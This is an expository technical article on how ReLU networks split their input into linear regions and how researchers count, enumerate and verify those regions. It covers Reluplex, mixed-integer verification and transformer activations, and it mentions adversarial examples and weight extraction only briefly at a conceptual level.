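# How verification, interpretability and attack research use the linear pieces of ReLU networks

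## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear pieces

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes it through a series of layers, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result, z, is the neuron's pre-activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

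Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function, called its activation function, to its pre-activation z. Without it, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. One of the simplest activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). The neuron is "on" when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and "off" when z is negative and becomes zero.

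The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The graph of a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is a continuous surface of flat facets, and the network is exactly linear on each facet. (Researchers in this field use "linear" for what mathematicians call "affine", meaning linear plus a constant.) Researchers use these facets to verify, interpret and attack networks.

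### One affine map for each activation pattern

For any input, each ReLU neuron in the network is either on or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, which some papers call a spline code. If the pattern is held fixed, a neuron that is on returns its pre-activation and a neuron that is off returns zero, so the network no longer has to take a max and computes only weighted sums.

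Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes this with a mask for each layer: a square matrix D that has a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer, weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2 then computes

f(x) = W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2 = (W2 D W1) x + (W2 D b1 + b2).

The first bracket is a constant matrix A and the second is a constant vector c, so f(x) is given by the local linear map Ax + c. A deeper network has more matrices to multiply, but the result is still one matrix and one vector. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) points out that A is the Jacobian, the table of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs. Ordinary deep-learning software computes the Jacobian, so nobody needs to multiply out the masks by hand. The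 vector c is then f(x) − Ax.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through completely:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
f = h1 − 2h2 + 0.5

The network labels an input "positive" when f is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. At the input (1, 2), the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so h1 is on, h2 is off, and f = 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. For every input with this on/off pattern, f = x1 + x2 + 0.5. The other three patterns each give a different formula.

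| h1 | h2 | Where in the plane | Local linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | top: x2 > x1 and x2 > −x1 | x1 + x2 + 0.5 |
| on | on | right: x1 > x2 and x1 > −x2 | −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5 |
| off | on | bottom: x2 < x1 and x2 < −x1 | −2x1 + 2x2 + 0.5 |
| off | off | left: x1 < x2 and x1 < −x2 | 0.5 |

The two diagonals x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the origin. Each wedge is a region, the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. The maps of two neighbouring regions give the same value on the diagonal between them. At (2, 2), the top map gives 2 + 2 + 0.5 and the right map gives −2 + 6 + 0.5, both 4.5. So f is continuous there, but its gradient changes from (1, 1) in the top region to (−1, 3) in the right one. An input where the gradient changes because some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero is called a kink.

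Every region of a ReLU network is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, though it may extend to infinity as the wedges do. A neuron in the first layer has an affine pre-activation, so fixing it as on or off restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are also affine functions of the input, and each adds another flat boundary. The same holds for each later layer. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

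Some on/off patterns cannot occur for any input. Sattelberg and colleagues give a network for the exclusive-or problem whose two neurons have pre-activations x + y + 1 and x + y. The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, because x + y would have to be both above 0 and below −1. The network therefore has three regions instead of four. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street shows a single layer of eight neurons with two-dimensional input, where only 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns can occur.

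Regions also differ slightly from "linear regions", although much of the literature treats them as the same. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes them. Two neighbouring regions can have the same local linear map, for instance when every neuron of a later layer is off in both. Together they form one linear region, which need not be convex. For typical weights most neighbours have different maps, so the distinction rarely changes a count by much, but a proof that relies on convexity has to use activation patterns.

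### How later boundaries bend

A first-layer neuron has a straight boundary across the whole input space, but a deeper neuron's boundary can bend. Suppose the running example has a third neuron, h3 = max(0, f). It switches where f = 0, and the formula for f depends on the wedge, so the boundary can change direction from one wedge to the next.

In the right wedge the equation −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5 = 0 gives a line of slope one third. In the bottom wedge −2x1 + 2x2 + 0.5 = 0 gives a line of slope one. The two meet at (0.125, −0.125), which lies on the diagonal x2 = −x1, exactly where h1 switches. The boundary of h3 is therefore a single line with a bend in it, and the bend sits on the boundary of an earlier neuron. It never enters the top or left wedge, because f is at least 0.5 in both. (The same bent line already separates positive from negative labels in the original network, with or without h3.)

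Adding h3 splits each of the right and bottom wedges in two, making six regions. All six are convex. A bent line always leaves a non-convex area on one side, but here the diagonal through the bend cuts that area into two convex parts.

Hanin and Rolnick prove the general version. Apart from exceptional choices of weights, the boundary of a neuron in layer j follows a single hyperplane within each region formed by the previous layers, so it can bend only where it meets a boundary from an earlier layer. They call this boundary a "bent hyperplane". It doesn't have to pass through every region. If every neuron in the previous layer is off in a region, the neuron's pre-activation is constant there, and the region contains none of its boundary unless that constant is zero.

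The exceptional weights occur easily in hand-made examples. Without the constant 0.5 in f, the pre-activation of h3 is zero throughout the left wedge, so the "boundary" of h3 includes a whole two-dimensional area. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) works out this case for similar small networks. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) avoids it by counting only the points where the neuron's linear behaviour changes. For generic weights, both definitions give the same set. The output layer usually has no activation function, so it adds no boundary of its own.

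### What three groups of researchers do with the pieces

People who verify networks want to prove claims about infinitely many inputs, for example that every image within a certain distance of a given one receives the same label. Testing cannot prove such a claim. Gokavarapu states the task as a search for a counterexample, meaning an input in the permitted set that breaks the specification. Within one region the search is easy, because linear programming finds the exact minimum of an affine function over a polytope. For example, the inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of (1, 2) by at most 0.4 form a square inside the top wedge. The lowest value of f on that square is 0.6 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.7, which proves that every input in it gets the positive label. The problem becomes hard when the permitted set spreads over more regions than a computer can visit.

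Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes, and they want a description that is both exact and readable. A local linear map is both on a small scale. At (1, 2) the weights are 1 and 1, so raising either input raises f equally. At (2, 1), on the other side of the diagonal, the weights are −1 and 3, so raising x1 lowers f and counts against the positive label. Each explanation is exact in its own region but can be badly wrong in a neighboring one. There is some evidence that many pieces are near-duplicates. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the local maps of networks that recognize handwritten digits and kept much of the original performance. Other researchers use the regions themselves as the units of explanation, an approach called the "polytope lens".

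Some attackers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that the network should give the same answer but does not. Within a region, the local map shows exactly how f responds to each small change, but beyond the region's edge it can be wrong. In the running example, no input in the top wedge has a negative label, so an attacker who starts from (1, 2) has to cross into another region to succeed.

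Other attackers want to recover the weights but can only submit inputs and read outputs. They look for kinks in the output. If an attacker holds x2 at 2 and raises x1 from 1 to 3, the output climbs with slope 1 until x1 reaches 2, then falls with slope −1. Some neuron must therefore have a pre-activation of zero at (2, 2). By finding more such points, the attacker can trace the line x1 = x2 and work out the neuron's input weights up to a common factor.

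### What transformers compute instead

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with one vector for each, and alternates two sorts of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, put ReLU in the feed-forward layers of the original design. Later models mostly use smooth activations, functions without kinks. The two most common are

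GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)
SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced GELU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for agents that play Tetris and Atari games; it also goes by the name Swish. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU in one form, as z times a gate between 0 and 1. The gate of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. The other two gates rise gradually.

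*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the gap between ReLU and GELU as z(1 − Φ(z)) for positive z, and by symmetry the gap is the same at −z. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gap is largest near |z| = 0.75, where it is about 0.17. Elfwing and colleagues report that SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. ReLU is zero for all negative z, so the largest gap between ReLU and SiLU is about 0.28, at z ≈ −1.28 and, by symmetry, at z ≈ 1.28. Both gaps approach zero as |z| grows.

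Small differences between activation functions can grow through the network. If GELU replaces ReLU in the running example, the neuron h2 returns −0.16 instead of 0 at (1, 2). The output weight of −2 turns this into +0.32, and f rises from 3.5 to about 3.81. With SiLU, f is about 3.90.

For methods that depend on exact linearity, GELU's lack of any straight segment is a bigger problem than the size of the gap. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as curved at all points, which is nearly right, since its second derivative is zero only at z = √2 and z = −√2. A GELU network therefore has no regions with an exact local linear map and no kinks for an attacker to find.

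Most recent models go a step further and use gated units. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, among them SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW) ⊗ xV) W2

Here ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two, and two of them act on the input directly. In Shazeer's comparison at equal parameter count, SwiGLU had a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (log-perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes SwiGLU as the common choice in modern transformers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports on a model released for use on personal devices, which has 52 layers with 19,968 gated units in each. Google's Gemma models use the same layout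 with GELU as the gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

A gated unit that uses ReLU, which Shazeer tested as ReGLU, is still not piecewise linear, because it multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. If the gate's pre-activation is x1 + x2 and the other branch computes x1 − x2, then wherever the gate is on, the unit returns the quadratic function (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2².

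Attention multiplies functions of the input as well. From the token vectors it forms three matrices by linear maps, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, and computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query vector. The softmax function turns each row of scores s into positive weights that sum to one, by replacing each score s_i with e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j). The output at each position is then a weighted average of the values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a transformer whose feed-forward layers use plain ReLU is still not piecewise linear.

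Attention is not piecewise linear even when ReLU replaces the softmax. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that it is then piecewise cubic. The product of queries and keys is quadratic in the input, ReLU does not raise the degree, and multiplying by the values makes it cubic. For example, if the input is one token, a single number x that serves as its own query, key and value, the output is x · max(0, x²) = x³. Lai and colleagues also show that t stacked layers give a piecewise polynomial of degree up to 3^t, which is 729 for the six encoder layers of the original transformer. The pieces are no longer polytopes, because the ReLU switches where a quadratic expression is zero, and that boundary is generally curved. With softmax, the function is not even piecewise polynomial.

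The remaining obstacle is normalization. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, rescale the vector a inside a layer by

y_i = g_i (a_i − μ) / σ + b_i

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of a, and the gains g_i and biases b_i come from training. The trouble is that σ depends on the current input. Batch normalization, an older method common in image networks, divides by a standard deviation that engineers estimate over many training examples and then freeze. Division by a constant is linear, so an image network with ReLU and frozen batch normalization keeps its pieces.

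Many language models use RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Without its gains, it maps both (1, 2) and (2, 4) to about (0.63, 1.26), because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the output. An affine map with that property throughout a region must be constant there. RMSNorm's output changes whenever the vector's direction changes, so RMSNorm is not affine on any region. The same argument applies to layer normalization for vectors of three or more entries. Lai and colleagues leave normalization out of their theorem because they have no way to include it, but they have no difficulty with a transformer's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

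## Computing and counting the pieces

Finding the linear region around a single input takes little more computation than running the network. Listing the regions that a line crosses takes more, and listing those that a plane crosses takes still more. Listing all the regions is feasible only for small networks.

### The region around one input

Evaluating a network involves computing every pre-activation, and their signs give the activation pattern. The Jacobian then gives A and c for the whole network. Finding the region's walls also requires a local linear map for each hidden layer. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) builds these maps one layer at a time by multiplying the previous layer's matrix and vector by the weights, adding the biases to the vector and applying the layer's mask.

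Suppose a neuron has weights w and bias b, and the layers before it compute A′x + c′ around the input. Its pre-activation is w·(A′x + c′) + b, which is affine in x. This expression must be positive if the neuron is on and zero or less if it is off. At (1, 2) in the running example, the two inequalities are x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which describe the top wedge.

A network with n neurons gives n inequalities, but many of them are redundant. If the example also had the neuron max(0, f), its inequality at (1, 2) would be x1 + x2 + 0.5 > 0, which already follows from x1 + x2 > 0. A program can test an inequality by using linear programming to look for a point that violates it and satisfies all the others. If such a point exists, the inequality corresponds to one of the region's flat sides, or facets. A region usually has few facets. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*,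 cite a bound of 2d for the average number of facets when hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space. In a plane, that means at most four sides on average, and Humayun and colleagues measured an average of four corners per region in each of the four trained networks they compared.

### The pieces along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called ExactLine that finds every kink on a segment between two inputs Q and R. The first layer's pre-activations change at a constant rate along the segment. If neuron i has pre-activation z_i(Q) at one end and z_i(R) at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction

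α_i = −z_i(Q) / (z_i(R) − z_i(Q))

of the way from Q to R. The algorithm keeps the fractions between 0 and 1 and sorts them. Between two neighboring fractions the first layer's pattern stays the same, so the second layer's pre-activations also change at a constant rate there. The algorithm applies the formula again on each piece, and continues in this way through the network.

On the segment from (1, 2) to (1.55, 0.35) in the running example, the pre-activation of h1 goes from 3 to 1.9, so it would reach zero at α = 3/1.1 ≈ 2.73, beyond the end of the segment. The pre-activation of h2 goes from −1 to 1.2, so it reaches zero at α = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45. The only kink is therefore at (1.25, 1.25). f falls from 3.5 to 3.0 before the kink and from 3.0 to 0 after it. Linear interpolation between the endpoints would give f = 1.75 at the midpoint, where the true value is 2.75.

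With the extra neuron max(0, f), the algorithm would apply the formula once more to each piece. On the first piece, f stays above zero. On the second, α = −3.0/(0 − 3.0) = 1, so the neuron switches at the endpoint (1.55, 0.35), which lies on the boundary between the two labels.

Each first-layer neuron switches at most once on a segment, so a layer of n neurons makes at most n + 1 pieces, and the next layer can cut each of these again. The maximum is the product of (width + 1) over the layers, a bound that *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses to check its counts. For three layers of 128 neurons, the maximum is 129³, or about 2.1 million. Sotoudeh and Thakur found far fewer pieces in practice, because most neurons never switch along the line. In three networks that classify small color photographs, the line from a black image to a test photograph had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100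 pieces, excluding some outliers. The algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

They also ran it on ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As they varied the distance to the other aircraft, they found a stretch of "strong left" inside a range that was otherwise "weak left", which evenly spaced test points had missed. They also used the method to test a theory of why adversarial examples exist. The method slows down on networks with large max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group. These layers are piecewise linear too, but they pushed the running time above an hour on networks built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

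### Two-dimensional slices

SplineCam, the program of Humayun and colleagues, does the same for a flat polygon in the input space, often in a plane through three chosen images. The first layer's boundaries cross the polygon as straight lines. The program finds every point where these lines meet each other or the polygon's edges, joins the points into a graph, and traces the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses a smaller polygon with a single first-layer pattern. Inside each smaller polygon, the local map makes the second layer's boundaries straight lines too, so the program can repeat the cutting for each later layer. Applying the same step to the output neuron gives the exact boundary between two labels.

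SplineCam found 132,569 polygons in 134 seconds for a random layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons using eight large graphics processors. The researchers had first replaced that network's max-pooling layers with simpler ones.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to its number of pieces. On one slice of input space through handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 pieces, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and each position adds another boundary.

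A slice misses every region that doesn't touch it. Humayun and colleagues took 20 randomly oriented slices around each of five images and found that the average area of a region changed little. This is some evidence that one slice represents its neighborhood, though five images in one network are a small sample. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists slices of more than two dimensions as future work.

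### Listing every region

To list all the regions, a researcher first chooses a bounded set of inputs, usually a box. The search forms a tree with the box as its root. The first layer divides the box into regions, which are the root's children. Each later layer divides the regions from the layer before it, and the leaves are the regions of the full network.

One way to build the tree is to take the neurons one at a time and try both states of each. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes such a search, which uses a linear program at each step to check whether some input satisfies all the inequalities so far. In the running example, h1 and h2 give four branches, all feasible. With the extra neuron max(0, f), there are eight candidates, and the linear program rules out the two that no input can produce.

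Yarbrough and colleagues instead move from region to region. Inside each parent their program, Hyperlyve, starts from one region, crosses each of its facets by flipping the matching neuron, and solves a linear program for the largest ball that fits in the region beyond. If there is room for a ball, the program adds the region to the list. Different parents share no descendants, so many processors can work at once. The program's main purpose is to prove that control systems are stable, but the authors also timed the listing alone on a 64-core machine:

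| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions in the chosen domain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (a landing game) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (formation flying) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

Two earlier programs failed to finish the last two networks within an hour.

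These timings suggest that listing every piece is practical for controllers with up to about ten inputs and several hundred neurons. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so researchers study their pieces along lines, or on small slices if they can accept minutes of computing per slice. They can compute the region around a single input for a ReLU network of almost any size.

### Degenerate boundaries and rounding

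Many enumeration programs assume that no more than d boundaries meet at any point of a d-dimensional space. Ordinary design choices can break this assumption. For example, if the first layer's biases are all zero, all of that layer's boundaries pass through the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues need this property for their stability proofs, and they report that the earlier program RPM returns wrong results on such networks.

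Two neurons can also share a boundary. Suppose the running example had another neuron with pre-activation 2x1 + 2x2, which is zero exactly where h1's pre-activation is zero. A program that tried to cross this boundary by flipping h1 alone would look for inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and 2x1 + 2x2 > 0. No input meets both conditions, so the program would wrongly report that there is no piece on the other side. Hyperlyve avoids this by flipping all the neurons on a shared boundary together.

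Rounding makes these cases harder, because a computer with limited precision cannot always distinguish boundaries that coincide from boundaries that run close together. Hyperlyve rejects any region whose largest ball has a radius below a small tolerance. If the tolerance is too large, the program misses thin regions, and perhaps others that it could reach only through them, while too small a tolerance can let rounding errors produce regions that don't exist. Because of rounding, SplineCam does most of its arithmetic in double precision, which uses considerably more memory. Rounding does less harm in ExactLine, where it mostly shifts a kink slightly along the line.

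Even with perfect arithmetic, two programs can return different counts because they count different things. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, compare six definitions of a linear region in use. In one example, a six-neuron network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, but two of them occur only on half-lines, so only five regions have any area. The function has three linear pieces, and one of them is not convex, so dividing the plane into convex pieces takes four.

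### How many regions a network can have

For one layer the maximum follows from a short argument. Let N(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time, as *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025) does. The earlier n − 1 hyperplanes divide the last one into at most N(n − 1, d − 1) parts, because the last one is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. Each part splits one existing region in two. Therefore

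N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d) + N(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and in zero dimensions there is only a single point, so N(0, d) = N(n, 0) = 1. The solution is

N(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Ten neurons on two inputs thus give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, although ten on/off states have 1,024 combinations. Eight neurons give at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, which the Jane Street example reaches. The 1,000 lines in the SplineCam test could form at most 500,501 regions on an infinite plane, and the chosen square contained about a quarter of that number. When a layer has n neurons and at least n inputs, the formula gives 2^n, so it doesn't rule out any of the on/off combinations.

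Adding layers can greatly increase the number of pieces. With a single input x, the two neurons max(0, x) and max(0, x − ½) can form the function 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. This function maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so applying a second copy to its output makes four pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons makes at most 21.

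Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding to prove a lower bound on the maximum number of regions. With d inputs and L layers of n neurons each, where n is at least d, some choice of weights gives at least ⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · N(n, d) regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. A network with two inputs and five layers of ten neurons can therefore reach 25⁴ × 56, or about 21.9 million, regions. It can have at most 56⁵, or about 551 million, because each layer cuts each existing region into at most 56 parts. If the same 50 neurons are all in one layer, they make at most 1,276 regions.

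Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) tightened the upper bound in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* by accounting for neurons that are off. Suppose a layer of ten neurons follows h1 and h2 in the running example. In the right wedge both h1 and h2 are on, and the new layer can make up to 56 regions. In the top and bottom wedges only one is on, so the new boundaries are parallel lines and make at most 11 regions in each wedge. In the left wedge both are off, so the new layer's input is constant and there is only one region. The total is at most 56 + 11 + 11 + 1 = 79, compared with 4 × 56 = 224 if the off neurons are ignored. A narrow layer therefore limits how many regions every later layer can add.

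Typical networks have far fewer regions than these maximums. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that with random weights and biases, under mild conditions, the number of regions is on average at most a constant times n^d/d!, where n is now the total number of neurons. The formula doesn't include depth. For 50 neurons and two inputs, n^d/d! is 1,250, close to the single-layer maximum. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, which can have even fewer regions. For ACAS Xu the expression gives about 20 billion, while Yarbrough and colleagues found 39,835 regions in a limited domain. Even a correct count may exaggerate how nonlinear a network is. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many nearby regions had similar affine functions.

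### Why exact counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also give fast algorithms for a large class of counting problems, including counting the solutions of a logical formula. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

The proof turns a graph into a network with one input per node and one neuron per edge. Each neuron's pre-activation is the difference between the inputs at the two ends of its edge. A region then fixes which end of each edge has the larger input, which can be drawn as an arrow on the edge. The arrows can never form a loop, because an input would then have to be larger than itself. Counting regions is therefore the same as counting the ways to draw arrows without loops, which was already known to be #P-complete. For example, a triangle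 has three edges and eight ways to draw the arrows. Two of these form loops, so its network has six regions.

The difficulty comes from the number of inputs, d. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) cites a theorem that, if d is fixed, a program can construct all the regions of one layer of n neurons in time proportional to n^d. This is practical for two or three inputs but not for an image.

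With more layers, it is hard even to approximate the number of linear pieces of the function, as distinct from the number of activation patterns. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network that is zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear piece is therefore NP-complete. In their construction with three hidden layers and d inputs, each solution adds 2^d pieces, so no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of less than 2^d + 1 unless P = NP. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could approximate the count for a single hidden layer. They also suggest looking for algorithms designed for trained networks, which have fewer regions and so might be easier to count.

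## Proving a property by checking every activation pattern

A verifier has to determine whether any of a network's regions contains an input that breaks a given property. It doesn't need to count the regions, and it can often rule out many at once.

### Stating a property

A property consists of a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It holds if no permitted input produces a forbidden output, so a verifier proves it by showing that no counterexample exists. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The methods below need both sets to be expressed as linear inequalities or finite combinations of them.

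Local robustness fits this form. The permitted inputs are a box around one input x, containing every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. An output is forbidden if a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. For a classifier with ten labels, the verifier must rule this out for all nine wrong labels. Repeating the test with different values of δ narrows down the robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different label.

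In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a two-gigabyte table of advisories with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

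In one property, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying toward the aircraft, with both planes above a minimum speed. An output violates the property if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

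Choosing the right property is a separate problem. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later accepted the behavior, because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.

### Finitely many patterns, but too many to try

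Within a single region, a linear program finds a counterexample if one exists. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n activation patterns, so checking them all eventually gives an exact answer.

In the running example, suppose the property is that every input in the box of half-width 1.2 around (1, 2) gets the positive label. Then x1 runs from −0.2 to 2.2, x2 runs from 0.8 to 3.2, and the forbidden outputs are f ≤ 0. The pre-activation of h1 lies between 0.6 and 5.4, so h1 is always on. The pre-activation of h2 lies between −3.4 and 1.4, so h2 is unstable, meaning that it can be on or off. Only two of the four patterns remain:

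- With h2 off, f = x1 + x2 + 0.5. Its minimum is 1.1, at (−0.2, 0.8).
- With h2 on, f = −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5. Its minimum is 0.7, at (2.2, 0.8).

Both minimums are above zero, so the property holds. For a somewhat larger half-width r, the minimums are 3.5 − 2r and 5.5 − 4r. The second reaches zero first, at r = 1.375, at the box's corner (2.375, 0.625). h1 is still on everywhere in that box, so the robustness radius is exactly 1.375.

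An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, activation patterns, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses that each join three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true.

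The proof turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The inner sum counts the true terms. If there are none, y is 0, and if there are one, two or three, y is 1. The network's output is the sum of y over all n clauses, and the forbidden output is n, so a counterexample is an assignment that makes every clause true.

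This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, while linear constraints also allow everything in between. To exclude those values, Katz and colleagues require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, where ε is a small number. But x = 0.5 also satisfies this requirement. With every input at 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so the network counts every clause as true even if the formula has no solution. The proof is easy to repair by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, which for x between 0 and 1 happens only when x = 0 or x = 1.

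NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Practical exact methods try to settle most neurons without trying both states.

### Reluplex: postponing the choice

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends it to ReLU neurons. It represents each neuron by two variables, the pre-activation z and the output y. At first it treats them as unrelated, except that y cannot be negative. The search then goes as follows:

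1. Simplex looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations and bounds. It writes some variables as combinations of the others, which it can change directly. When one of the dependent variables is out of bounds, simplex swaps its role with that of a variable that has room to move, then corrects it. If no variable has room, this branch of the search has no solution.
2. If the values also satisfy y = max(0, z) for every neuron, they give a counterexample and the search ends.
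3. Otherwise the program picks a neuron that breaks this rule, changes y to fit z or z to fit y, and returns to step 1.
4. If the program has already tried to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 and searches each one.

Suppose the program is looking for f ≤ 0 in the running example's box, and its current values are those of the input (1, 2). Then h1 has output 3, h2 has pre-activation −1 and output 0, and f is 3.5. Simplex can bring f down to 0 by raising the output of h2 to 1.75, because no constraint connects that output to the pre-activation yet. But h2 then violates the ReLU rule. Lowering its output to 0 makes f too large again, and its pre-activation can't be raised to 1.75 because x1 − x2 is at most 1.4 in the box. If further repairs fail, the program splits on h2. f is at least 1.1 in one case and at least 0.7 in the other, so no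 input in the box gives f ≤ 0.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. If the lower bound of a pre-activation rises above zero, the neuron must be on and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. When a contradiction follows from an early split, the program undoes all the later splits at once.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

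In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) solve the whole problem with a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

The method starts by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every pre-activation z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron's output y is always 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always z. Only an unstable neuron needs a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities connect the variables:

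y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u · a
y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

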